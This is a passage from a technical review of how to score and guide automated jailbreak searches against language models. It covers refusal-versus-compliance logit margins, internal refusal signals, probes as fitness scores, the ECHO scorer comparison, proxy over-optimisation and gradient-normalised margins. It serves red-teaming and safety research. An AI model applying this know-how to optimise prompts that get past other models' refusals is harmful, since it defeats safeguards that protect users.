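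The test includes only successful jailbreaks, so it doesn't measure the opposite error, in which the first word changes but the model still refuses. The rate of that error strongly affects what share of flagged prompts are real successes. Suppose a researcher tries 1,000 jailbreak prompts, 200 succeed, and a changed first word flags 180 of those. If the first word also changes in 1% of the 800 failures, there are 8 false alarms, and 96% of the flagged prompts are real successes. If it changes in 20% of the failures, there are 160 false alarms, and the share falls to 53%.

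A logit margin could do better than the first word on both errors. Changing "I cannot" to "Sorry" changes the first word, but the margin stays negative if both openings are in the refusal set. Two replies can also open with the same word when its probability was 99% in one case and 52% in the other, and the margin can reflect that difference. But the margin could do worse if the token lists are badly chosen. The error rates of 10.0% and 5.5% therefore apply only to the first word.

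### Separate signals for refusal and compliance

Two prompts can have the same margin for different reasons inside the model. A language model builds its internal state by adding the outputs of many components, mainly attention heads, which carry information between token positions, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. Researchers can calculate how much each component adds to the refusal logit minus the compliance logit, which is the margin with its sign reversed. Apart from a normalisation step, these contributions add up to that difference.

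He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakLens*, did this for five Llama and Vicuna models and seven jailbreak methods. They chose their token pairs by finding the words most closely tied to the model's internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests. For Llama-2-7B the pair was "Sorry" and "Sure". For Vicuna-7B it was "Unfortunately" and "Title", which also suggests that the words that open a compliant reply vary between models.

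In Llama-2-7B, an attention head in layer 21 contributed most to refusal, and one in layer 26 contributed most to compliance. The table gives the strength of each head's signal, scaled so that the refusal head's is 1 on ordinary harmful requests and the compliance head's is 1 on harmless ones. Among jailbreak methods, DeepInception wraps a request in layers of fiction, GPTFuzz varies human-written templates, and AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm.

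| Prompt | Compliance head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| GCG | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| GPTFuzz | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| AutoDAN | 0.02 | 0.76 |

GCG left the refusal signal at full strength and added a compliance signal of almost normal size. GPTFuzz weakened the refusal signal and added very little compliance. Either change raises the margin, so you can't tell from the margin alone which one occurred. You can't tell from changes in the raw refusal and compliance logits either, but you can from the figures for the heads, because each is a difference between two logits.

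The results in He et al. only partly support their conclusion that every jailbreak method suppresses the refusal signal and strengthens the compliance signal. GCG barely changed the refusal head's activity in Llama-2-7B, and two other methods left it slightly above normal in Vicuna-7B.

They also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the model's internal state. On Llama-2-7B, its accuracy approached 99% from about the tenth layer. Jailbreak prompts that the probe scored as more harmless also tended to shift the two heads further toward compliance. The correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 across the five models, which means that one measure accounts for about 41% to 62% of the variation in the other. However, both measures are internal, and the model eventually answered every prompt in the comparison, so the result can't show how well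 either measure separates refusals from answers.

Some of those answers came after an initial refusal. In an AutoDAN example, the refusal signal was strong during the model's first few words but then faded, and the model gave the harmful instructions. A first-token margin would probably have classed that reply as a refusal. He et al. followed the signals through the whole reply partly because earlier work had looked only at the first token.

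### What happens when researchers intervene

The calculation He and colleagues used measures how strongly a head pushes toward one token or the other, not what the model would do without that head. It also counts only a component's direct effect on the output, so it leaves out any effect an early component has by activating a later one. This may be why the important components they found in Llama-2-7B are all in the later layers, from about layer 20.

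Kumar and Ahuja changed the model's internal state directly and found that much earlier layers matter. They started with a jailbreak that had worked and replaced a small part of the internal state, at one token position, with the matching part from the original prompt, which the model had refused. They chose the replacement they estimated would bring the first-token probabilities closest to those of the refusal, then repeated this up to 20 times. On Llama-3.1-8B, six to eight replacements in the early layers were enough on average to restore the original first token. Gemma-3-27B needed about nine, and the method worked reliably on that model only in layers 36 and later.

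In one Llama example, two replacements in layer 11 restored the refusal. The first strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, and the second weakened one that responds to harmless requests for code. This is consistent with separate signals for refusal and compliance. The results for the same prompt were harder to interpret in layer 3, where the last of five replacements strengthened a feature linked to harmless questions and the model refused anyway. Kumar and Ahuja suspect they misread that feature.

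These experiments are partly circular too, because the method tries to change the first token and the main results measure success by that same token. Kumar and Ahuja therefore ran HarmBench's grader on full replies to 50 of the Llama prompts. Their method left fewer successful jailbreaks than two rival methods at every layer they tested, so restoring the first token seems to help restore the refusal as a whole. But the altered internal states can also influence every later token, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the first one.

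Li and Liu also tried removing the "refusal direction", a single direction in a model's internal state that Arditi and colleagues had linked to refusing. With the prompt unchanged, this raised the success rate from zero to 60% on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 2% to 11% on the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B. An ending from Li and Liu's search moved the internal state away from this direction 2.5 times as far as a random ending did, so the endings act on something that helps to control refusal. They probably work in other ways too, because on the smaller model the ending raised success to 25%, more than removing the direction did.

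Qi and colleagues' experiment with forced first words is still the clearest causal evidence that a reply's opening affects the rest of it, because the experiment changed only the start of the reply. Harmful replies fell steeply when the model was forced to begin with a refusal. The experiment doesn't show that the margin affects the reply other than by determining which opening the model is likely to write.

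### Models that reason before they answer

For a reasoning model, a researcher first has to decide which token counts as the opening. The first reasoning token takes little compute to score but looks unpromising, because Ri and colleagues found that its identity predicted almost nothing about refusal.

The first token of the visible answer is a better candidate for measuring the score, because Weng and colleagues found a strong push toward refusal there. But they measured what the components contributed and did not test how often the margin correctly predicted the final reply.

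A margin at that position also depends on the preceding reasoning, so a researcher needs to sample several chains of thought and combine the results. Averaging the margins can give the wrong probability of a compliant opening. If the margin is +1 after 80% of the chains and −9 after the other 20%, the average is −1, which suggests a probability of about 27%. Converting each margin to a probability before averaging gives the correct figure, about 58%.

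Li and Liu include one model with a reasoning format, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. Its format keeps the reasoning and the final answer in separate channels. They started the reply in the final-answer channel, which skips the reasoning stage that sets such models apart. The best ending they had found on Qwen models succeeded on 50.4% of requests, compared with 41.5% for a plain affirmative phrase. Both figures are success rates rather than margins.

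The newest models that Li and Liu, Kumar and Ahuja, and He and colleagues tested are from 2025, and the error rates they found may not apply to later models. Li and Liu also report, though they didn't study it systematically, that compressing a model's weights to save memory can change the margin substantially, so a compressed copy may need its own check. A useful check would include both refused and answered prompts, use some jailbreak methods to choose the token lists and cut-off, and measure the errors on other methods. The score's failures in Kumar and Ahuja's tests cluster by method, so splitting the prompts at random would put the same methods in both sets and make the score look more reliable than it is.

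## How does the score guide an automated search for jailbreaks, and how good a guide is it?

In each round, an automated search proposes changed versions of a prompt, scores them, and keeps the best as the starting point for the next round. This score is called the fitness signal.

A pass/fail result is a poor fitness signal when the model almost always refuses. If the model refuses all 50 candidates in a round, they all score zero, and the search can only choose among them at random. The margin still separates them, because a candidate at −6 is closer to compliance than one at −8, even though the model would almost always refuse both. Detecting that difference by sampling could take thousands of replies per candidate, whereas computing the margin takes one forward pass.

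Researchers can also grade full replies. *REPRO* (2026) notes that pass/fail signals are sparse against robust models and gives failed attempts partial credit, for example when the model writes something useful before it refuses.

A finer scale helps the search only if candidates that score slightly higher are closer to jailbreaking the model.

### What each signal reads and what it costs

The early automated searches used target log-likelihood. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) took this score from GCG and used it to rank readable prompts in a genetic algorithm. Unlike GCG, AutoDAN doesn't need gradients to propose changes, only the log-probabilities of the target sentence. Text-only interfaces don't provide those, so AutoDAN is not strictly a black-box method, although later papers sometimes call it one.

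The first-token margin that Li and Liu use needs no target sentence. A probe, a simple classifier like those He and colleagues trained on internal states, can give a score before the model has finished processing the prompt. Rating the full reply requires no access to the model's internals, but the model has to write the reply first.

| Fitness signal | What it reads | Access needed | Cost per candidate |
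|---|---|---|---|
| Target log-likelihood | Probability of one fixed opening | Log-probabilities of chosen tokens | One pass over prompt and target |
| First-token margin | Refusal and compliance tokens at one position | Logits or log-probabilities of both sets | One pass over the prompt |
| Internal probe | Internal state partway through the model | Model weights, plus a probe trained for that model | Part of one pass |
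| Rating of the full reply | The text of the reply | Text only | A generated reply and a run of the rater |

Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Before Decoding*, tested whether a probe could replace AutoDAN's usual score. They trained probes on about 10,000 prompts to distinguish requests a model should refuse from those it should answer. In their version of AutoDAN, the probe ranks the candidates, the target model answers the top-ranked ones in full, and a language model judges whether any answer is a successful jailbreak. They ran it on 100 requests per model. In the table, "block" means the layer at which the probe read the model's internal state.

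| Target model | Starting template, no search | AutoDAN with its usual score | AutoDAN with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 34% | 100% | 92–100% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 4% | 87% | 82–96% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, block 1 | 0% | 89% | 28–32% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, block 10 | 0% | 89% | 79–82% |

On the largest model, using the probes at block 10 lowered the success rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and cut the time per round by 60% to 72%. The total time saved also depends on how many rounds AutoDAN needs, which varies a lot between runs, so the trade may not be as good as it looks.

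The search did just as well on the small models, but a control experiment shows that the probe contributed little there and that most of the success came from repeated rewording. Collu and colleagues reversed the score, so that the search kept the candidates that the probe rated most likely to be refused. The success rate barely changed, staying between 90% and 99% on Llama-3.2-3B and between 89% and 92% on Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B. With four of the probes, the reversed search did 2 to 7 points better.

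A search can succeed even with a useless score because it needs only one success among many attempts. If each candidate had an independent 5% chance of working, testing 40 would produce at least one success about 87% of the time. A high success rate is therefore evidence for a score only if the same search does worse with a random or reversed one. Collu and colleagues report no reversed search for the 27B model, but the large gap between its block 1 and block 10 probes suggests that the quality of the score mattered for that model.

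Test accuracy would not have predicted any of this. The best probes in the first half of each model classified more than 99% of held-out prompts correctly, and accuracy was similar across most layers. But those tests compared harmful requests with harmless ones, while a search has to rank many wordings of one harmful request. A probe can separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly and still rank those wordings badly. The logit margin calls for the same caution, because its clearest successes so far are in separating base models from safety-trained ones.

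### When the scale of the score matters

Applying a strictly increasing function to the score doesn't affect a search that uses only the order of the candidates, because the order stays the same. For example, margins of −4, −1 and +2 correspond to odds of about 0.02, 0.37 and 7.4, and to probabilities of about 2%, 27% and 88% among replies that open with a listed token, and all three measures rank the candidates identically. Adding a constant to the score or dividing it by ten also preserves the ranking, provided that the search does the same for every candidate.

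This no longer holds once a search averages scores. Suppose that someone wants one prompt change that works on two models, and the logits of model A vary over a much wider range than those of model B:

| | Margin on A | Margin on B | Average | Average after dividing A's margins by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change X | −10 | −1 | −5.5 | −1.75 |
| Change Y | −6 | −3 | −4.5 | −2.25 |

Y has the higher average on the raw margins and X has the higher average after the division, even though the division doesn't change the ranking on any one model. Without the division, model A dominates the average because its numbers are larger. Averages over different requests to one model have the same weakness, since a large gain on one request can outweigh small losses on many others. If the aim is to maximise the expected share of compliant openings, averaging the probabilities of a compliant opening avoids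 the problem. But those probabilities barely change when every margin is strongly negative, which is when a search most needs guidance.

Scale also matters when a search samples candidates with probabilities that depend on their scores. AutoDAN keeps its top candidates by rank, but it draws others with probabilities given by a softmax of their log-likelihoods. If two candidates have log-likelihoods of −10 and −12, it is 7.4 times as likely to draw the better one. Dividing both by a target length of 20 tokens gives −0.5 and −0.6, which leaves the ranking unchanged but reduces the ratio to 1.1. AutoDAN also averages scores across all the prompts that contain a given word, and these averages depend on scale too.

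A fixed stopping threshold is another such case, and it affects the most direct comparison of fitness signals so far.

### The scorer comparison in ECHO

In *ECHO*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used ratings of the full reply to guide the search. Their scorer, HarmSig, is a small language model trained on 29,744 replies from jailbreak attempts to predict the average harmfulness rating given by three larger models. To find out how much HarmSig contributed, they replaced it with three other scorers and kept the search procedure and budget the same. They attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 100 harmful requests from AdvBench.

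The random scorer assigned each candidate a random number. The keyword scorer counted how many of the request's main words appeared in the reply. The affirmative-opening scorer used the average log-probability of the tokens in "Sure, here is", mapped to between 0 and 1 by an increasing function. Two judges that had not guided the search then rated the results: StrongREJECT, which gives a score from 0 to 1, and HarmBench's classifier, which gives a yes or no.

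| Scorer | StrongREJECT (mean) | HarmBench success | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.062 | 1% | 74.0 s |
| Keyword | 0.099 | 2% | 74.5 s |
| Affirmative opening | 0.253 | 8% | 81.9 s |
| HarmSig (full reply) | 0.793 | 59% | 81.8 s |

The affirmative-opening score did help guide the search, since it clearly beat the random scorer on StrongREJECT. Its lead over keywords on HarmBench rests on only six requests. But its StrongREJECT score was about a third of HarmSig's, and its HarmBench rate was about a seventh of HarmSig's. Its improvement over the random scorer on StrongREJECT was roughly a quarter of HarmSig's.

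A gap this large is unlikely to be noise. When Wu and colleagues reran their full method on the same 100 requests for another experiment, its single best prompts had a HarmBench rate of 67%. If the 59% also refers to single best prompts, the two runs differ by 8 percentage points. That is about the affirmative-opening scorer's entire success rate, but far too little to explain the gap.

It is less certain how much of this comes from the signal itself. Wu and colleagues designed HarmSig and had tuned the mix of edits in their search to raise HarmSig scores. They tested the other scorers with the same search, without retuning it for them.

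The stopping rule may have hurt the affirmative-opening scorer too. In the main experiments, the search ends early once any candidate's score passes a threshold, which requires the tokens of "Sure, here is" to have a geometric mean probability of only about 3%. A candidate would pass if "Sure" had a log-probability of −12 and each of the three tokens after it had −0.5, even though the model would open with "Sure" only about six times in a million. It is unclear whether the rule applied in this comparison. Random scores would have passed the threshold within a few rounds, yet the random search ran for almost as long as the others, which suggests that the four scorers did not all use the same loop.

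Another limit of the comparison is that it shows which signal is better per candidate, but not which is better per unit of computing. The search with random scores took 74 seconds per request, even though a random score doesn't require a reply from the model, so the loop probably generated every reply regardless of the scorer. The affirmative-opening score doesn't need those replies either, so a search designed around it could have skipped them and scored many more candidates in the same time.

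Wu and colleagues conclude that the affirmative-opening scorer obtained agreeable openings but failed to steer the rest of the reply. Their table doesn't establish this, because the scorer would also do badly if the search rarely obtained those openings. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) hand-labelled 800 replies to GCG prompts on four models. About 90% of the attempts on Llama-2 failed, and most of those failures were direct refusals, which makes the second explanation plausible for that model. On Gemma-2, the typical failure was a hollow answer after an agreeable opening.

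This comparison did not include a two-sided margin. The nearest evidence is in ECHO's main results, which include DSN, a gradient-based method that rewards an affirmative opening and penalises refusal tokens. On HarmBench, DSN did better than GCG on Llama-3.1-8B (40% against 30%), Qwen2.5-7B (65% against 46%) and Gemma-3-12B (6% against 1%), although its StrongREJECT score on Llama-2-13B was lower (0.174 against 0.216). These results weakly support including refusal in the score, but DSN and GCG may differ in other ways.

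DSN also shows that token-level signals can exceed 8% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Over 520 requests, it reached 54% on HarmBench, close to the 58% for ECHO's single best prompts. The StrongREJECT scores were much further apart, at 0.385 for DSN and 0.685 for ECHO. Reading the full reply may therefore improve the content of the answers more than it increases the number that pass a yes/no jailbreak test.

The search procedure mattered as much as the scorer. Simpler procedures that also used HarmSig scored between 5% and 48% on HarmBench, compared with 59% for the full method. The weakest, simulated annealing, scored 0.161 on StrongREJECT, lower than the affirmative-opening scorer did with the full method's search procedure. Simulated annealing uses the size of score differences to choose its next step, so the scale of HarmSig's scores could explain part of its poor result.

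Llama-2-7B-Chat is also an old target, from 2023. Wu and colleagues tested the prompts they had found for it on GPT-5.4, without searching further. By HarmBench's criterion, the best prompt never succeeded, and at least one of the best 25 succeeded for 10% of requests. This tests how well the prompts transfer, but it can't show which scorer would guide a search better on a newer model.

### What happens when a search selects hard on a proxy

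A score can be a fairly good predictor on ordinary prompts but a much worse one on the prompts that a search selects. A researcher with access to the logits can calculate the margin exactly, but it is an imperfect proxy for outcomes such as the chance of a harmful answer. Picking the highest score favours prompts for which the margin overstates that chance.

Suppose 100 candidates are equally good, and the error in each margin is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The top candidate will look about 5 units better than it is. With 1,000 candidates the overstatement grows to about 6.5 units, so a longer search makes the winner's score more misleading. If the candidates also differ in real quality, and quality and error have equal variance, about half of the winner's lead over the average candidate will be real. Statisticians and decision theorists call this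 overstatement the optimizer's curse.

In that example, selection still finds better candidates than chance would, but their scores overstate how well they work. The outcome is worse if the highest scores belong to a different kind of candidate, such as Zou and colleagues' example of a prompt that asks for a joke instead. An ordinary sample of prompts might contain none like this, but a search that rewards "Sure" can favor them.

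Robotics researchers can test how well a learned score guides a search, because they can compare it with the true score. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), a planner chose a robot's movements using a scorer learned from human preferences. Searching harder lowered the true return on every task except one. With a perfect scorer, harder search maintained or improved the return on all but one task, so the search itself was mostly not the cause of the decline. The paper concludes that researchers can check a scorer only where it will be optimised. For a jailbreak score, that means measuring its errors on the prompts that the search selects.

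*AmpleGCG* (2024) tracked the candidate suffixes GCG produced for one request to Llama-2-7B-Chat. Candidates with a lower loss (a higher target log-likelihood) were more likely to work, but some with a very low loss failed and many with a higher loss succeeded. In the low-loss failures, the loss was much higher on the first token of the target response than on later ones, and the model tended to open with a refusal. A first-token margin would catch these failures.

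*TACS* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in GCG. The loss fell steadily during the search, while the success rate stayed low for a long time and then rose in irregular bursts. The paper calls this "selection-stage reward hacking", but the pattern alone doesn't prove it. An accurate score could produce the same curve, because under greedy decoding a prompt succeeds only once its margin crosses zero, so a steady climb from −9 to −1 yields no successes. Evidence of reward hacking would be candidates that keep failing even though their scores are high enough that they should succeed.

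Zhu and colleagues found such candidates. In their 800 replies, direct refusals became rarer as the loss fell, but the overall failure rate stayed above 80% because incomplete or unfaithful answers replaced them. They then skipped the search and wrote the target opening into the reply themselves, which is equivalent to a perfect score. Direct refusals disappeared, but success was not significantly higher than with GCG, so a better search could not have fixed the problem for these models and this target.

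Zhu and colleagues replaced the standard target opening with ones chosen for each model, selecting openings that the model was fairly likely to write and that tended to lead to complete answers. GCG's success rate on Llama-3 rose from 16% to 70% under their stricter criterion. A score based on a reply's first words can therefore be a strong guide if those words predict the rest of the reply well. ECHO's comparison used the standard opening, so it provides little evidence about this improved version.

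Developers can also deliberately make a search's proxy for success unreliable. *Snare* (2026) describes a defence called TrapSuffix, which trains a model so that searches end up at prompts that seem to work but don't. AutoDAN counts an attempt as successful when the reply contains no refusal phrases, but under this defence, every reply that met that criterion on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B was harmless. A proxy that is reliable on one version of a model may therefore fail completely on the next.

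Ratings of the full reply are also proxies, and a search can exploit them in the same way. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a review of such failures, cites 47 contract-analysis cases in which an exploited language-model judge passed 100% of the work, compared with 68.1% for a clean baseline. HarmSig is clearly vulnerable to this because it scores the reply without the request, so its score doesn't show whether a dangerous reply answers the question.

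Wu and colleagues guarded against that risk by using judges that had not guided the search to decide which replies were successful. They also had two people rate 200 of the replies without seeing any scores. The raters counted 70.5% and 72.5% as successful, compared with 71% for HarmBench, so the search doesn't seem to have gained much by exploiting flaws in HarmSig. But these replies came from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-13B, and no one has done the same check on the replies in the four-scorer comparison.

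## What does normalising by gradient magnitude change?

"Normalising by gradient magnitude" can mean two operations. The first divides a prompt's logit margin by the magnitude of the margin's gradient. This estimates how far the prompt is from a tie between refusal and compliance, and it can change how prompts rank. The second, used in a search, rescales the gradients from several requests or models before adding them so that none dominates the sum. This changes the direction in which the search moves.

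### From a margin to a distance

A gradient measures how a score responds to small changes in its input. Words can't change by small amounts, but a model converts each token into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, which can. Each layer then produces new vectors. A researcher with the model's weights can calculate how the margin would respond if any of these vectors changed slightly. The gradient points in the direction in which the margin rises fastest, and its magnitude is the rise per unit of movement in that direction.

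A first-order expansion treats the margin as a straight slope:

new margin ≈ old margin + (gradient · movement)

For a movement of a given length, the dot product in brackets is largest when the movement points along the gradient. It then equals the gradient magnitude multiplied by the length of the movement. Raising a margin of −4 to zero takes a dot product of 4, so with a gradient magnitude of 8 the shortest movement that works has length 0.5. In general:

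estimated distance to the tie = size of the margin ÷ gradient magnitude

The normalised margin is this distance with the margin's sign attached. In this invented example, it reverses the ranking of two prompts:

| | Margin | Gradient magnitude | Normalised margin | Odds of "Sorry" over "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | −4 | 8 | −0.5 | 55 to 1 |
| Prompt B | −2 | 1 | −2 | 7.4 to 1 |

Prompt B has the higher raw margin, but prompt A is closer to the tie. A is still no more likely to succeed as written, because the odds in the last column depend only on the raw margin. Dividing by a positive number also keeps the margin's sign, so the normalised margin can't improve a prediction of how the model will open its reply. It might better predict how easily a further change to the prompt would alter that opening.

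Li and Liu describe the raw gap between refusal and compliance as the minimum reduction needed for a successful jailbreak. But that reduction is measured in logits, and closing a gap of 4 logits may take a small or a large change to the prompt's representation.

The formula comes from research on image classifiers. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) used it to find the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier mislabel it. The formula is exact for a linear classifier. For a neural network, DeepFool takes the step given by the formula, recalculates the gradient at the new point and repeats until the label changes. On the GoogLeNet classifier, its average change was 0.19% of the size of the image, compared with 4.7% for a method that takes a single step based on the signs of the gradient. Part of that gap arises because the single-step method used one step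 size for all images, large enough to fool the classifier on 90% of them.

DeepFool's results support the repeated procedure more than the formula alone. A normalised margin uses only the gradient at the starting point, so it corresponds to DeepFool's first step. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues caution that even the full procedure may not find the smallest change.

### What cancels and what doesn't

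Doubling every logit would double prompt A's margin to −8 and its gradient magnitude to 16, leaving the distance at 0.5. On a single model, the doubling wouldn't change how prompts rank by margin either. Dividing by gradient magnitude changes that ranking only when the magnitude differs between prompts.

Comparing models is harder because the division removes the scale of the logits but introduces the scale of the representation. Suppose two models give identical replies, but one uses embeddings ten times as large and compensates in its next layer. That model's gradients with respect to the embeddings would be a tenth as large, so every prompt would appear ten times as far from the tie. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues avoid a similar problem by dividing each distance by the size of the original image. A researcher could likewise divide by the length of the prompt's representation.

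DeepFool also shows that the most likely alternative isn't always the nearest one. Suppose "Sorry" has a logit of 10, "Sure" has 8 and "Here" has 7. The maximum-based margin is −2, because it uses "Sure". If the gradient of the logit difference from "Sorry" has magnitude 2 for "Sure" and 6 for "Here", the estimated distances to a tie are 2/2 = 1 for "Sure" and 3/6 = 0.5 for "Here". To find the nearest tie, a researcher has to calculate a separate ratio for each compliance token, which requires computing more gradients.

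The model's behaviour may not change at the tie, either. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) defines a decision boundary as the inputs for which at least two classes share the highest probability. If "Sure" and "Sorry" tie at a logit of 5 while "The" has 7, the most likely opening on both sides of the tie is "The".

### Where the estimate breaks down

A gradient close to zero makes the ratio very large. With a margin of −3 and a gradient magnitude of 0.01, the estimated distance is 300. The margin may be that hard to move, or the gradient may be small only around this prompt and much larger just beyond it. Adding a constant to the denominator keeps the ratio finite, but the constant then largely determines the result. In this example, a constant of 0.1 gives a distance of about 27, and a constant of 1 gives about 3.

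Researchers who study image classifiers call a related problem gradient masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) defines it as a situation where a network's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples, even though they still exist.

CLEVER, a robustness score for image classifiers, is meant to reduce this risk. It samples gradients at many points near the image, estimates the largest gradient magnitude, and divides the margin by that estimate. If the largest magnitude were known exactly, the result would be a guaranteed minimum distance, because the margin could not change faster than its steepest slope. But CLEVER only estimates it, so the score is not a guarantee. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) showed that the score can still be too high when gradients are masked.

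*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that the score uses logits, which avoids one cause of vanishing gradients, and that sampling many points makes it likely that some fall outside a flat region. It accepts that steps with no usable gradient, such as rounding pixel values, remain a concern. Goodfellow's objection applies more strongly to the normalised margin, which uses the gradient at only one point. The margin overestimates the real distance if the slope gets steeper along the way and underestimates it if the slope flattens out.

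Text adds a difficulty that images mostly don't have, because a prompt can only change from one token to another, whereas a pixel can become slightly brighter. Suppose prompt A has a margin of −4 and a gradient of (8, 0) at one token, so the estimated nearest tie lies 0.5 along the first axis. If the closest usable replacement token lies at (0.3, 0.9) relative to the current one, switching to it is a movement of length 0.95, nearly twice the estimated distance, but would raise the margin by only about 2.4, to −1.6. Jumps between tokens can also be long enough for the gradient to change along the way, which makes the predicted change in margin unreliable.

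The result also depends on how the researcher measures length. The usual choice is Euclidean length for both the movement and the gradient. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show that if the limit is instead on the largest change to any single coordinate, the margin should be divided by the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Two prompts with the same margin can swap places as a result:

| Gradient (margin −4 in both cases) | Distance, Euclidean length | Distance, largest single change |
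|---|---|---|
| (8, 0, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (3, 3, 3, 3) | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The choice of layer matters even more. In most language models, each logit is the dot product of the model's final vector and a fixed vector for that token. The gradient of the "Sure" logit minus the "Sorry" logit with respect to the final vector is therefore the difference between the two tokens' fixed vectors. This difference is the same for every prompt, so dividing by its magnitude can't change how the prompts rank. The gradient varies between prompts only at earlier layers, and a researcher has many of these to choose from with no obvious reason to prefer one.

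If the gradient covers every token in the prompt, prompt length also affects the normalised score. With a gradient of magnitude 1 at each position, the overall magnitude is 5 for a 25-token prompt and 10 for a 100-token prompt. At equal margins, the longer prompt looks twice as close to the tie because it has more tokens to move.

*Geometry-Lite* (2026) uses three measures of whether a prompt looks safe or unsafe at every layer: its distance to the average of each class, its cosine distance to its nearest neighbours, and its score under a fitted linear boundary. It treats these as complementary views of the same representation. A normalised margin calculated at one layer with one norm is likewise only one of many possible distance measures.

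### Rescaling gradients before adding them

A search for one prompt change that works on several requests has to combine the gradients from all of them. Suppose the gradient for request 1 is (10, 0) and the gradient for request 2 is (0, 1). The raw sum is (10, 1), which points almost entirely in the direction that helps request 1. If each gradient is first rescaled to length 1, the sum is (1, 1), which points equally in both directions. The table shows the gain that a first-order expansion predicts for a step of length 1:

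| | Predicted gain, request 1 | Predicted gain, request 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 9.95 | 0.10 | 10.05 |
| Sum of rescaled gradients | 7.07 | 0.71 | 7.78 |

Rescaling increases progress on request 2 about sevenfold and reduces progress on request 1 by about 29%. The raw sum gives a larger total gain, so rescaling makes sense only if the aim is to succeed on many requests rather than to maximise the sum of the scores.

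Zou and colleagues say they clipped the gradients from several requests to unit norm before adding them. Clipping normally shortens any vector longer than the limit and leaves the others alone, which stops large gradients from dominating but doesn't boost small ones.

Rescaling gradients doesn't rescale the scores, so a search that ranks candidates by their average raw margin can still favour the model or request whose margins are largest in magnitude.

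### Why likelihood gradients fade

Whether a small gradient should be scaled up depends partly on why it is small. The gradient of the target log-likelihood shrinks as the target becomes likely. For a one-token target, the derivative with respect to the target's own logit is one minus the target's probability, and the derivative with respect to any other token's logit is minus that token's probability, so all of them approach zero as the target's probability approaches one.

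The margin is a plain subtraction, so its gradient is always +1 for the compliance logit, −1 for the refusal logit and zero for the rest. Its magnitude is the square root of 2, whatever the probabilities are. In a three-token vocabulary:

| "Sure" | "Sorry" | "The" | Gradient magnitude, log-likelihood of "Sure" | Gradient magnitude, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 84.4% | 4.2% | 1.22 | 1.41 |
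| 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.65 | 1.41 |
| 99% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.013 | 1.41 |

The gradient of the log-sum-exp margin with respect to the logits has entries that sum to +1 over the compliance tokens and −1 over the refusal tokens. Its magnitude depends on how evenly those totals are spread within each set, but it can't be zero. With 8 compliance tokens and 24 refusal tokens, it stays between 0.41 and 1.41.

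These figures are gradients with respect to the logits. The gradient with respect to the prompt's representation is the logit gradient multiplied by how strongly the representation affects the logits, and that effect can be close to zero for the margin as well. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) gives the formula for the model's last layer, where the gradient is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the target, multiplied by the output weights. The paper studies training on refusals, but the formula is the same for an affirmative target.

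*Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same derivative to suggest why optimised jailbreak prompts tend to lower the model's logits. Reducing the loss on "Sure" raises that token's logit and lowers all the others. The paper offers this as intuition, because an attacker changes the prompt and can't set each logit separately.

Fading gradients cause more trouble in attacks on image classifiers. The attacker often tries to lower the probability of the correct label, which may start near 100%, so the gradient is smallest at the start. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) explains that a computer's limited precision can round the gradient to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. The paper's alternative loss divides one difference between logits by another. Rescaling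 the logits then has no effect on the loss, and computing the denominator doesn't require a gradient. Across the models tested, the attack that used this loss had the smallest worst-case shortfall against the best attack. However, the ratio is not a distance, because it doesn't account for how the logits respond to changes in the input.

In a jailbreak search, the gradient of the target log-likelihood shrinks once the affirmative opening is already likely. This can help a search over several requests, because requests that already get an affirmative opening contribute little to the summed gradient, and the others determine its direction. Rescaling every gradient to length 1 would remove that benefit. With the values in the table, a request at 99% would go from about 1% of the combined gradient length to half of it. A search that uses the raw margin lacks this benefit even without rescaling,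 because the margin's gradient with respect to the logits is as large for a request at +5 as for one at −5.

### Has anyone tested the normalised margin?

No published experiment appears to compare a refusal–compliance margin with the same margin divided by its gradient magnitude. The case for dividing therefore rests on general margin theory and on image classifiers, whose inputs can change almost continuously.

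*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) provides the closest comparison, testing a margin between compliance and refusal against simpler statistics on a small set of Llama prompts. The overall size of the logits was nearly useless for identifying successful attacks, but entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens, was informative. The result for logit size is weak evidence about normalisation, because the size of the logits is not the size of a gradient. The raw margin reached an AUROC of at least 0.964 on 60 examples with each of five token lists. That leaves little room for improvement, although the paper presents the result as a sanity check because few of the attacks succeeded.

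*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) uses a gradient to predict how a training update will change a model's margin, then makes the update and measures the actual change. Researchers could do the same with prompt edits to test whether first-order predictions stay accurate when one token is replaced with another. A normalised margin would also have to predict how much editing a prompt needs better than the raw margin does, which is a stricter test than correlating with success.

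Even if the normalised margin passed, it would be harder to compute than the raw one, because the gradient requires a backward pass through the network and access to the model's weights.

### Gradient magnitude as a warning sign

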